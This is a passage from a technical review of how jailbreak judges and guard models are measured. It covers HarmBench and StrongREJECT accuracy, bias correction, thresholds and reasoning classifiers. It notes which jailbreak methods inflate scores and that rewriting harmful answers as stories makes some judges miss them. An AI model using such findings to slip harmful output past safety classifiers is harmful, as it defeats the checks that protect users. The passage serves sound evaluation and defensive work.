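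Mazeika and colleagues document the judge well in some places and incompletely in others. It agreed with the human labels on all but 41 of the 600 answers (93.2%). They also tested it on three kinds of difficult case: answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. It got 93% to 98% of these right, compared with 28% to 45% for a list of refusal phrases. But the passage on human labelling ends with two empty headings, "Annotation instructions" and "Inter-annotator agreement". A list of success criteria elsewhere in the paper partly makes up for the missing instructions. The agreement rate also does not separate missed harmful answers from false alarms.

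Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, started from a failed reproduction. Another group had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues repeated the test, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge asks a language model three questions about each answer: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two answers are ratings from 1 to 5, which the software rescales to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

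score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

If an answer does not refuse and is rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing, it scores (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. Researchers who need a yes-or-no result usually count scores above 0.5 as successes.

The judge comes in two versions. The first is a set of written instructions that works with any capable model; Souly and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini. The second is a small downloadable model, Gemma 2B, that they trained on about 15,000 answers scored by the first version. To test both, they paid five people to rate 1,361 answers that four models gave to requests altered by 17 jailbreak methods, and took the median rating for each answer.

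| Judge | Average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | Rank correlation with human ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge, an earlier set of instructions | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, downloadable model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The judge that checked for a list of refusal phrases scored the average answer too high by almost half the scale, and its ranking of the methods was closer to the reverse of the correct order than to the correct order.

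The HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges are now considered old, but no new standard has replaced them. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2026) describes a fragmented field in which some researchers use one of these two judges, some train their own, some prompt a general-purpose model, and some never state how they graded the answers.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) graded eight jailbreak methods with a list of refusal phrases, an older trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The phrase list counted one translation-based method as successful in 96.0% of 150 cases, the classifier in 62.7% and Qwen3 in 2.7%. The method ranked first of the eight with the phrase list and the classifier, but last with Qwen3. For one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 answers selected for grading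 had only translated the request back into English.

The classifier gave another method a success rate of zero, while Qwen3 gave it 37.3%, so the classifier was not simply more lenient. Nobody has checked Qwen3 against human labels in this role, and the tests that Souly and colleagues ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2B do not apply to a different model given the same instructions.

### Error rates when the writing style changes

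In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four downloadable judges on a public set of 300 answers, which three people had labelled by majority vote as harmful (110) or harmless (190). The experiments used a random 50 of each. Another language model rewrote these answers as bullet points, as formal news and as stories, without changing what they disclosed. A person relabelled the rewritten answers and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time.

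| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Rewritten as stories | Harmless answers flagged: original | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the four judges missed more harmful answers when the answers were written like stories. Bullet points made all four slightly more accurate. The news style doubled the HarmBench judge's miss rate to 24% and had little effect on the others.

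A shift of this size would distort comparisons between models. If half of a model's answers are harmful, the HarmBench judge would report a success rate of 55% for the original wording and 39% for the stories. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look 16 points safer than an equally harmful model that doesn't.

With only 50 harmful answers, each miss adds two percentage points to a judge's miss rate. The HarmBench judge's misses rose from 6 to 18, which chance is unlikely to explain, but WildGuard's rose only from 1 to 6. The original figures for the newer judges may also overstate their accuracy, since their makers released them after the dataset and could have trained them on it or on similar material. The HarmBench judge was right on 83% of the original answers, ten percentage points below the agreement rate in its own paper.

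### Two judges on 5.3 million answers

In their largest experiment, Beyer and colleagues ran ten jailbreak methods against 25 models, using 300 HarmBench requests. They had no human labels for this experiment, but graded all 5,269,564 answers with both the HarmBench judge and the downloadable StrongREJECT judge. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates throughout, as expected from its stricter definition.

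The gap between the judges varied by up to 25% between jailbreak methods and by up to 24% between models, which affects comparisons more than a constant gap would. It differed widely even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so someone comparing two defences built on Mistral could reach different conclusions with different judges.

Beyer and colleagues infer that at least one of the judges, and probably both, must disagree with the human ground truth. But the judges use different definitions of success, so this doesn't follow. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, two judges with different definitions can disagree without either making an error. The experiment shows that the choice of judge affects some models much more than others, but it cannot show which judge is right.

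The same paper includes a smaller case with human verdicts. A 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the 313 StrongREJECT requests. The automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe (Beyer and colleagues read these values off a chart). A gap that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000 if the models were equally safe. With human grading, the figures were 92% and 90%, and a gap of that size would arise by chance 38 times in 100. The automated judge underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than 5, which accounted for most of the apparent difference.

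### An audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on a larger scale. The researchers ran five jailbreak methods against four downloadable models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The StrongREJECT judge graded every answer, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. (The introduction gives 6,442, apparently an error, since the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 total 6,642.) Labellers rated compliance from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful, and ignored whether the information was correct. When the researchers rechecked 90 assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

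The audit then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these answers: HarmBench, LlamaGuard-3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. On average they did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench judge was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% accurate on Gemma 27B's. A different threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the jailbreak method (random scoring gives 0.5). Combining the judges did not solve the problem either, because they often made the same mistakes.

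Selection partly explains the contrast with the 93.2% in the HarmBench paper. The StrongREJECT judge had already filtered out plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most answers in most jailbreak tests. A judge can perform at chance on the remaining answers and still be right about most answers overall. The chance-level result therefore applies to answers that one judge had already accepted as jailbreaks, rightly or wrongly, and its error rates do not carry over to a benchmark that grades every answer.

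The false alarms are more informative. According to the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper prints 78% and 22% beside these counts, which is the wrong way round. The counts are probably correct, because the paper also reports fewer answers at each higher human rating from 1 to 5. If so, StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of the answers it flagged. Its stricter definition can't explain this, since an answer that gives useful help should also count as compliance.

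The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. The paper charts the results without listing the values, but Best-of-N, the method with the highest published rate, had the lowest rate after correction. Best-of-N tries many candidate answers, so it has many chances to produce a false positive. At the overall precision of 22%, a published rate of 90% would fall to about 20%, although precision differed between methods.

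The researchers also offer a remedy, a subset of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. They chose these requests using the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so accuracy will probably be somewhat lower on new answers. A benchmark limited to easily graded requests also provides little information about harms that are hard to grade, such as subtle propaganda.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

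Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. A full correction needs both error rates, as in the invented chatbot test. With p for the true share of harmful answers, q for the observed rate, r for the judge's recall and f for its false positive rate,

q = f + (r − f) × p, so p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and supplies code that computes the estimate and a confidence interval.

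If a judge has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and two models have observed success rates of 30% and 25%, the corrected rates are (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 14.3% and (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 7.1%. If 143 of the first model's 1,000 answers are harmful, the judge flags 129 of them and 171 of the 857 harmless ones. The total is 300, which matches the observed 30%. The first model therefore gives harmful answers twice as often as the second, although their observed rates differ by only five percentage points.

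In the same example, precision is 129/300, or 43%, and multiplying 30% by it gives 12.9%. This is the true rate of 14.3% times the recall of 0.9, so correcting for precision alone gives too low a figure unless the judge misses no harmful answers. The audit could correct only for precision, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had rated harmless, which are needed to estimate its recall.

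### Uncertain error rates

In practice, r and f are estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) obtains them from a calibration set, a separate sample of human-labelled answers. Small errors in f have a large effect when most answers are harmless. The table keeps recall at 0.9 and varies only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Corrected rate if the judge flags 30% | Corrected rate if the judge flags 25% |
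|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| 15% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| 25% | 7.7% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | −8.3% |

A share of answers cannot be negative, so a negative result means either that the error rates do not fit the test or that the observed rate is unusually low by chance.

The uncertainty from all three estimates combines approximately as

variance of p ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²,

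where n is the number of answers in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set. Suppose that the test has 400 answers and the calibration set 100 of each kind. The corrected rate of 14.3% then has a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 26%. If r and f were known exactly, the interval would run from 8% to 21%. About two thirds of the variance comes from the false positive rate, so anyone with money for more labels should spend it on harmless answers.

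The divisor matters most for weak judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the difference r − f the judge's J and notes that the variance grows as 1/J². Even before counting the errors in r and f, correction roughly doubles the variance of the observed rate when J is 0.7 and multiplies it by 25 when J is 0.2. The verdicts of a judge at chance contain no information about harm, and the formula then divides by zero because r equals f.

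### Error rates that differ between systems

More labels do not help if the judge's error rates on the labeled answers differ from those on the answers being scored. Benchmarks that compare several models usually apply one pair of error rates to all of them, and the studies above give good reason to doubt that one pair fits every model.

Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two models each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the judge reports success rates of 46% for model A and 60% for model B. These numbers imply a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on A's answers, against 0.90 and 0.30 on B's. The judge is more likely to flag B's answers whether or not they are harmful, and the accuracy figure doesn't show this.

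Correcting each model with its own error rates gives 50% for both. Correcting both with the average rates, 0.83 and 0.23, gives 38% for A and 62% for B. This widens the false gap from 14 points to 23, because the correction divides it by a J of 0.6. A shared correction can therefore make a comparison less accurate than no correction would, while making it look more rigorous. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* identifies the same danger for comparisons in general.

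A judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier paper's finding that two judges often misclassified one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Error rates can also differ between jailbreak methods. A method that confuses a model may cause it to produce disordered text full of words from the request, which a judge may classify as compliance. These errors inflate the method's measured success rate.

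Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new method, defence or model check about 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand. This will expose a judge that has stopped working, but the sample is too small to correct results for the judge's errors. With 50 harmless answers and a false positive rate of 20%, the estimate of that rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

### When an imperfect judge can still rank systems

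A biased judge may be good enough for the many researchers who only want to know which model is safer or which method is stronger. Beyer and colleagues present the case for flawed judges, though they hold the opposing view. The case is that automated grading is the only practical option at scale, its definitions are becoming more precise, and other parts of machine learning have advanced rapidly with metrics known to be biased.

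The formula supports this defence if r and f are the same for every system. The observed rate is then f plus a fixed multiple of the true rate. As long as r exceeds f, the system with the higher true rate will also have the higher observed rate, apart from chance. Readers can then use the ranking without knowing the values of r and f.

If the judge's error rates differ between models, the models' ranking can reverse. In the example with observed rates of 30% and 25%, suppose the judge's false positive rate is 26% on the second model's answers instead of 20%. The second model's observed rate rises to 30.6%, so it looks worse than the first, although its true rate is half as high.

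The gap needed to tell two systems apart depends on how much the judge's error rates vary between them. Suppose a share p of each system's answers is harmful, and the judge flags a share f of harmless answers and a share r of harmful ones. The two systems' observed rates will then differ by (1 − p) times the difference in f plus p times the difference in r. For the HarmBench judge, switching from ordinary wording to stories lowered f by 8 points and r by 24. This alone creates a gap of about 10 points when a tenth of the answers are harmful and 16 points when half are. Smaller gaps between models with noticeably different styles should therefore count as ties until somebody has checked the judge on both.

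The rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 that Souly and colleagues found are encouraging, but the jailbreak methods were tested on only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The methods also differed greatly in strength, and a judge can rank such a list mostly correctly while misordering methods of similar strength, which are often the ones compared in published claims of progress.

### What to document about a judge

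*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026) contains the most detailed checklist of what a judge's makers should disclose. The checklist comes from medicine, where hospitals have begun to use language models to check notes and advice written by other language models, but most of it also applies to jailbreak judges.

| Entry in the clinical checklist | Equivalent for a jailbreak judge |
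|---|---|
| Fixed configuration: model version, full instructions, rubric, example answers, generation settings, rule for combining scores | The same, with the threshold, the length of answer the judge receives and the rule for requests with several answers |
| Source of the human labels: qualifications, blinding, how raters settled disagreements, original ratings | The same, with the definition of success; labellers should not know which model or method produced an answer |
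| Share of failures in the human labels and the full two-by-two table | Counts that let readers calculate r and f |
| Recall, specificity (the share of harmless items passed) and predictive values, with confidence intervals | The same, for each model and each jailbreak method |
| Separate results for random and deliberately difficult samples | Ordinary answers kept apart from awkward cases such as a refusal followed by compliance |
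| Random review of cases that the judge did not flag | Human labels for some of the answers that the judge passed as harmless |
| Acceptable performance, set in advance | A limit on how far error rates may differ between systems in a comparison |
| Monitoring for changes in the judge | Rescoring of a fixed set of labelled answers after every update |

The entry on configuration matters because small changes can alter a judge's results. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of software that writes notes on medical visits, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They treat any update to the underlying model as a new judge, even if the product keeps its name.

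The full two-by-two table of judge and clinician labels is needed because a judge can have a high agreement rate and still be useless. In one constructed example, a judge disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, missing five unsafe notes and raising five false alarms, so agreement is 90%. The judge has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five.

The checklist asks for results by criterion, such as accuracy or completeness, but not by the system under test. This is its main gap for benchmarks, and makers of benchmarks can fill it by reporting a judge's errors for each model and each method, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. They should also disclose whether the judge helped to produce the answers it grades. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-30B both guided some of their jailbreak methods and graded the results. Abou Mrad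 and colleagues warn that when a hospital team uses the same arrangement and keeps whichever version of a system scores best, it favours errors that the judge overlooks.

Labelling answers for every combination of model and method would be expensive. Estimating a false positive rate of 20% to within 3 points takes about 680 harmless answers, so the 250 combinations in the experiment by Beyer and colleagues would need about 170,000. A large benchmark can realistically cover only some combinations, and its documentation should list them. Comparing two models under one method takes far fewer answers, about 1,400 harmless ones and a smaller number of harmful ones. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to have 1,361 answers rated five times each.

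## Guard models: high accuracy, low recall at a strict false positive rate

A guard model that wrongly flags a harmless message in a live service blocks a legitimate user, whereas a judge that makes the same mistake distorts a benchmark. Companies therefore want very few false positives from guard models. In a study done at Apple, Chegini and colleagues write that the tolerable rate for such services is often below 1%. A guard model that looks accurate at its usual threshold can miss most harmful messages once a company makes the threshold strict enough to reach that rate.

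### From a probability to a verdict

Most guard models are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing a word, a language model gives every candidate a raw number called a logit, which is higher for likelier words. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe", then

score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)).

With u = 1.2 and s = 2.0, the score is 0.31, so the message passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3.

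A threshold of 0.5 is the usual default because a model that always picks the more likely of the two words writes "unsafe" whenever u exceeds s, which is the same as a score above 0.5. This threshold does not account for the consequences of errors or how many messages are harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, describes 0.5 as common practice and argues that it is often a poor choice.

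Much of the software around guard models discards the score. *Llama Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a wrapper that returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. IBM's Granite Guardian answers yes or no, according to *GraniteGuardian* in the same documentation. Tasawong and colleagues found that commercial services often return levels such as low, medium and high, or whole numbers from 0 to 7. A user who receives only a verdict cannot adjust the threshold, and one who receives three levels has only two useful thresholds to choose from.

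### What the makers publish

| Document | Test data | Results for the classifier | Threshold | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card for Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | In-house, not described | Recall, false positive rate and F1 | Not stated | None |
| Technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | One in-house set, two named public sets | Accuracy in-house, F1 on the public sets | Not stated | None |
| Download page for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (OpenAI) | None | None | Not stated | None |

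Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* documents a classifier for text and images. For English answers, it reports a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61%. At these rates, if 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, only about 6% of the answers the classifier flags will be harmful. Meta doesn't state a threshold, but its sample code has the model output its most likely verdict, so the figures probably describe that default behavior.

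For seven other languages, recall is 43% and the false positive rate is 3%. Llama Guard 4 may be worse at recognising harm in these languages, or its scores may run lower in them, which would make the same threshold stricter. A curve for English would show recall at a 3% false positive rate, which would help to settle this. Some outside evidence comes from Tasawong and colleagues, who measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, on the same prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard 4 scored 92.6 out of 100 in English and 84.6 in the other languages, so it ranked prompts less accurately in those languages. However, only one of them, Thai, is on Meta's list.

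OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that read a written policy and reason about it before giving a verdict. The larger one has an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. On OpenAI's in-house test, it gives the right verdict under several policies at once for 46.3% of the texts. Most of the remaining tables cover how the models behave as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. The limitations section is more helpful. OpenAI reports there that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its own reasoning classifier reviews.

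Tools with the same F1 can have very different false positive rates. A tool with 95% recall and 69% precision has an F1 of 80%, as does one with 69% recall and 95% precision. If a tenth of the messages are harmful, the false positive rate is 4.7% for the first tool and 0.4% for the second. A company that can tolerate at most 1% would reject the first and accept the second.

The download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* advertises "Reasoned decisions, not just scores" and links to the model card for details. The written reasoning helps a moderator understand a verdict, but it can't replace a score for someone who needs fewer false alarms.

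Announcements of other guard models emphasise rankings. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, announced Qwen3Guard as state of the art on major safety benchmarks. Its risk levels give users at least a coarse way to be stricter or more lenient. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that a small classifier outperforms models up to seven times its size. Buyers need to know whether such a lead holds at a particular threshold or on an average.

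Outside comparisons can have the same defect. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, treats recall as the critical metric. It reports a recall of 84% for a Qwen guard model with 4 billion parameters, while larger models, including Llama Guard at 12 billion, missed up to 75% of the unsafe content. Recall is not enough to compare tools, because one that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Tasawong and colleagues found a much smaller gap in how well the models rank English prompts, with an AUPRC of 94.1 for the 8-billion version of Qwen3Guard and 92.6 for Llama Guard 4. The comparison is loose because the test data and one of the models differ, but it suggests that part of the gap in recall comes from the models' default thresholds.

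Makers can publish more than this even in a very sensitive field. In November 2026, OpenAI released a model card with evaluation details for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call the release rare, since platforms had depended on a few opaque classifiers whose makers were reluctant to be the first to publish such details. Margaret Mitchell, first author of the original model card paper, is a co-author.

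### The Apple study

Chegini and colleagues tested whether a classifier does better if it reasons in writing before its verdict. They used nine test sets for safety classification, where the model decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer is safe. They used six for hallucination detection, where it decides whether the documents supplied with a question support the answer.

The researchers tested three groups of models. The first were language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with no special training for the task. The second were reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B. The third were specialized models, consisting of Llama-3-8B, which the researchers trained on about 128,000 safety examples with written reasoning, and two sizes of Lynx, an existing hallucination detector. Each model classified every item once with reasoning and once without, and the researchers computed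 the score in the same way both times. To stop the reasoning models from reasoning, they inserted an empty reasoning section.

The specialist safety classifier gave the following results, averaged over the nine test sets.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the 0.5 threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
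| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning version caught about one harmful item in seven, while the version without reasoning caught two in five. At the default threshold, the reasoning version had a recall of 76.9% (coincidentally also the other version's accuracy) and a false positive rate of 15.3%. A reader who saw only its accuracy and default recall would consider it the better tool.

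On some test sets, recall fell to zero. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On answers to these requests, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of the harmful answers at the default threshold, 2.6% at a false positive rate of 5% and none at 1%.

The pattern held in every model that Chegini and colleagues tested on safety, though its size varied a great deal.

| Model | Accuracy with / without reasoning | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, with / without |
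|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained for safety | 80.6% / 76.9% | 13.8% / 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 77.7% / 80.0% | 29.5% / 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% / 80.5% | 24.1% / 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% / 80.4% | 8.1% / 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% / 81.7% | 16.1% / 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 80.2% / 81.9% | 22.3% / 39.9% |

The loss of recall is better established than the gain in accuracy, which was small or absent for most of these models. Training on written reasoning also widened the gap for Llama-3-8B from 2 points to 26.

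Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps when users can accept more false positives. Their hallucination results support this, but on average over the safety test sets, recall with reasoning did not exceed recall without it at any false positive rate they tabulated (up to 15% for some models). The specialist's higher accuracy with reasoning may therefore be partly due to the default threshold of 0.5. On the OpenAI moderation set, for example, the version without reasoning ranked the items better (AUROC 0.950 against 0.921) but was much less accurate (66.6% against 81.4%) because 0.5 was a poor threshold for it.

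The averages also combine results from different thresholds, because each test set has its own threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. A company usually applies one threshold to all its traffic.

### How confident errors reduce recall

Reasoning pushed most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of items the model got wrong. Without reasoning, many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and errors tended to have less extreme scores than correct verdicts.

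To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each word and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message from ToxicChat, it rose from 9% to 99%. Across all the harmless items that a model had wrongly flagged, the average probability rose steadily towards certainty as the reasoning went on.

To reduce its false positive rate from 15.3% to 1%, the specialist classifier has to stop flagging about 14 of every 15 harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold does this with little loss of recall if those items have lower scores than the harmful ones. If their scores are just as high, the threshold has to rise into the cluster near 1, and the classifier misses more harmful items too. If the scores did not separate harmful from harmless items among those flagged, the classifier would also keep only one in 15 of the harmful items it had caught,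 and recall would fall from 76.9% to 5%. The measured recall of 13.8% is closer to that figure than to the 40.0% that the same model reached without reasoning.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same problem in a guard model for images and text. With reasoning, 99.8% of the model's scores were zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

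Confident errors reduce recall less when there are few of them. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at its default threshold. The threshold therefore needed little tightening to reach a false positive rate of 1%, where recall was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning. A maker can't assume that either version is better on a new kind of data.

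Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they instructed the model to write "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, which raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. This instruction narrowed the gap but didn't close it overall. Second, they averaged the scores with and without reasoning. On CovidQA, this gave a recall of 79.2%, higher than either version alone, but it requires running the model twice.

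Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. At a false positive rate of 1%, QwQ-32B's average recall on the safety sets was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and on several sets it was zero. The likely cause is that models repeat a few numbers. If many harmless and harmful items have a stated confidence of 95, no threshold can separate them. This matters to anyone who builds a curve from a service that returns only text.

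### Moving the threshold

The default threshold can also be too strict. Tasawong and colleagues tested three models as guards at different thresholds, using a benchmark of 21,640 items that people had written or checked in eight languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked near a threshold of 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. For Gemma 3 27B, a general model without guard-specific safety training, the threshold hardly mattered, and the model flagged too much at every setting. A comparison at 0.5 would therefore understate the performance of the first two models but hardly affect the third's.

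The F1 peak at a threshold near 0.1 also shows that the scores aren't accurate probabilities. If they were, the threshold with the highest F1 would equal half of that F1, so the highest F1 would be only about 0.2, far below what these models achieve. Their scores must be too low for many harmful items.

Accurate probabilities and good ranking are separate properties. Expected calibration error is a common measure of how accurate the probabilities are. Testers group predictions by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the differences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard had a high AUPRC but also a high calibration error and many wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90%. Users of such a model can't read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm. Simple rescaling can correct the probabilities, but it doesn't change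 the ROC curve if it keeps the items in the same order, so it wouldn't have raised the recall of the Apple study's reasoning classifiers at a strict false positive rate.

The benchmark also doesn't show that a threshold of 0.1 is a better default for everyone. About half the items in its two largest parts are harmful, and F1 scores on such data favor tools that flag liberally. In a service where one message in a thousand is harmful, the same threshold could produce more false alarms than moderators can handle.

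### Why two users can need different tools

If one tool's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better for every user and ranks higher on any sensible summary metric. But many curves cross, and then the ranking depends on the false positive rate the user operates at, as it does for Lynx-8B, the smaller hallucination detector in the Apple study.

| False positive rate | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning |
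|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| 3% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| 5% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| 15% | 77.9% | 71.6% |

To choose a tool and a threshold, a user can compare expected costs. Let b be the base rate, r the recall, f the false positive rate, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Then

expected cost per item = b × (1 − r) × M + (1 − b) × f × A.

Suppose a shop uses Lynx-8B to check its chatbot's answers before customers see them. Of every 1,000 answers, 50 are unsupported. A miss costs the shop $10 in refunds, and a false alarm costs $5 because an employee has to write the answer instead. A hospital uses the same detector on summaries of medical guidance, where 200 in every 1,000 are unsupported. A miss there costs $100, and a false alarm costs $5 of a nurse's time. The costs and base rates are invented, but the recall figures were measured for Lynx-8B.

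| Version and false positive rate | Shop's cost per 1,000 answers | Hospital's cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, 1% | $315 | $10,746 |
| With reasoning, 1% | $371 | $12,960 |
| Without reasoning, 15% | $855 | $6,284 |
| With reasoning, 15% | $823 | $5,030 |

The shop should use the strict threshold with reasoning off, and the hospital should use the loose threshold with reasoning on. The settings at 3% and 5% would cost both of them more. Accuracy (83.0% against 71.9%) and AUROC (0.876 against 0.843) are both higher with reasoning on, so a shop that relied on either figure would buy the wrong version.

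The formula also gives a rule for moving along a curve. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if recall rises by at least

(1 − b) × A / (b × M)

points. For the shop this comes to 9.5 points, and for the hospital to 0.2. Without reasoning, moving from a false positive rate of 1% to 3% gains 3.7 points of recall per point, which is far too little for the shop and plenty for the hospital.

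A miss is usually worse than a false alarm, but that alone doesn't justify treating recall as critical, as *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* does, because harmless messages are so much more common than harmful ones. In the earlier hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, the looser setting caught 30 more harmful conversations but raised about 900 more false alarms, so it was better only if a miss was more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

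AUROC barely reflects this, because it is the equally weighted average of recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a tool that caught nothing there would lose at most 0.01. The reasoning classifier that caught none of the harmful XSTest answers at a false positive rate of 1% had an AUROC of 0.894 on the same data. Most of the average comes from settings at which a guard model would block a large part of its legitimate traffic.

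Small differences in AUROC can also accompany large differences in false alarms. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks that combine images and text. Its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.955 for its closest rival, JailDAM. A second test used unusual harmless inputs, such as very long questions and questions that require several steps of reasoning. SelfGuard wrongly flagged 20.2% of them and JailDAM 34.9%, while both caught about 99% of the harmful inputs. Some of the contrast arises because the second test used harder harmless data. A company would still learn much more from that test, including that neither detector is ready to block users at that threshold.

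### The case for a single number

People who buy or regulate guard models have good reasons to want a single performance figure. A procurement officer can't rank eight bids by performance curves that cross, and a regulator can't write "a good curve" into a rule. An installed tool also runs at one threshold, so its performance at other thresholds doesn't affect the people whose messages it screens.

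This argument is strong for a hosted service that returns only verdicts, where the maker sets one threshold for everyone. It is weaker for a downloadable model, which different companies will run at different thresholds. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026), for instance, shows developers how to build filters around Mistral's classifier and calibrate the thresholds to their own policies. These developers need to know how the classifier performs at thresholds the maker didn't choose.

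Curves also let makers pick a flattering point after seeing the results. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that adjusting the threshold raised a jailbreak detector's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. Its ROC curves come from a test set of 50 items, so changing two or three verdicts noticeably changes F1. If makers choose the best threshold on the same items they use to calculate the reported score, some of the gain is luck. The F1 peaks near 0.1 on the Southeast Asian benchmark would have the same problem if a maker reported them as its model's performance.

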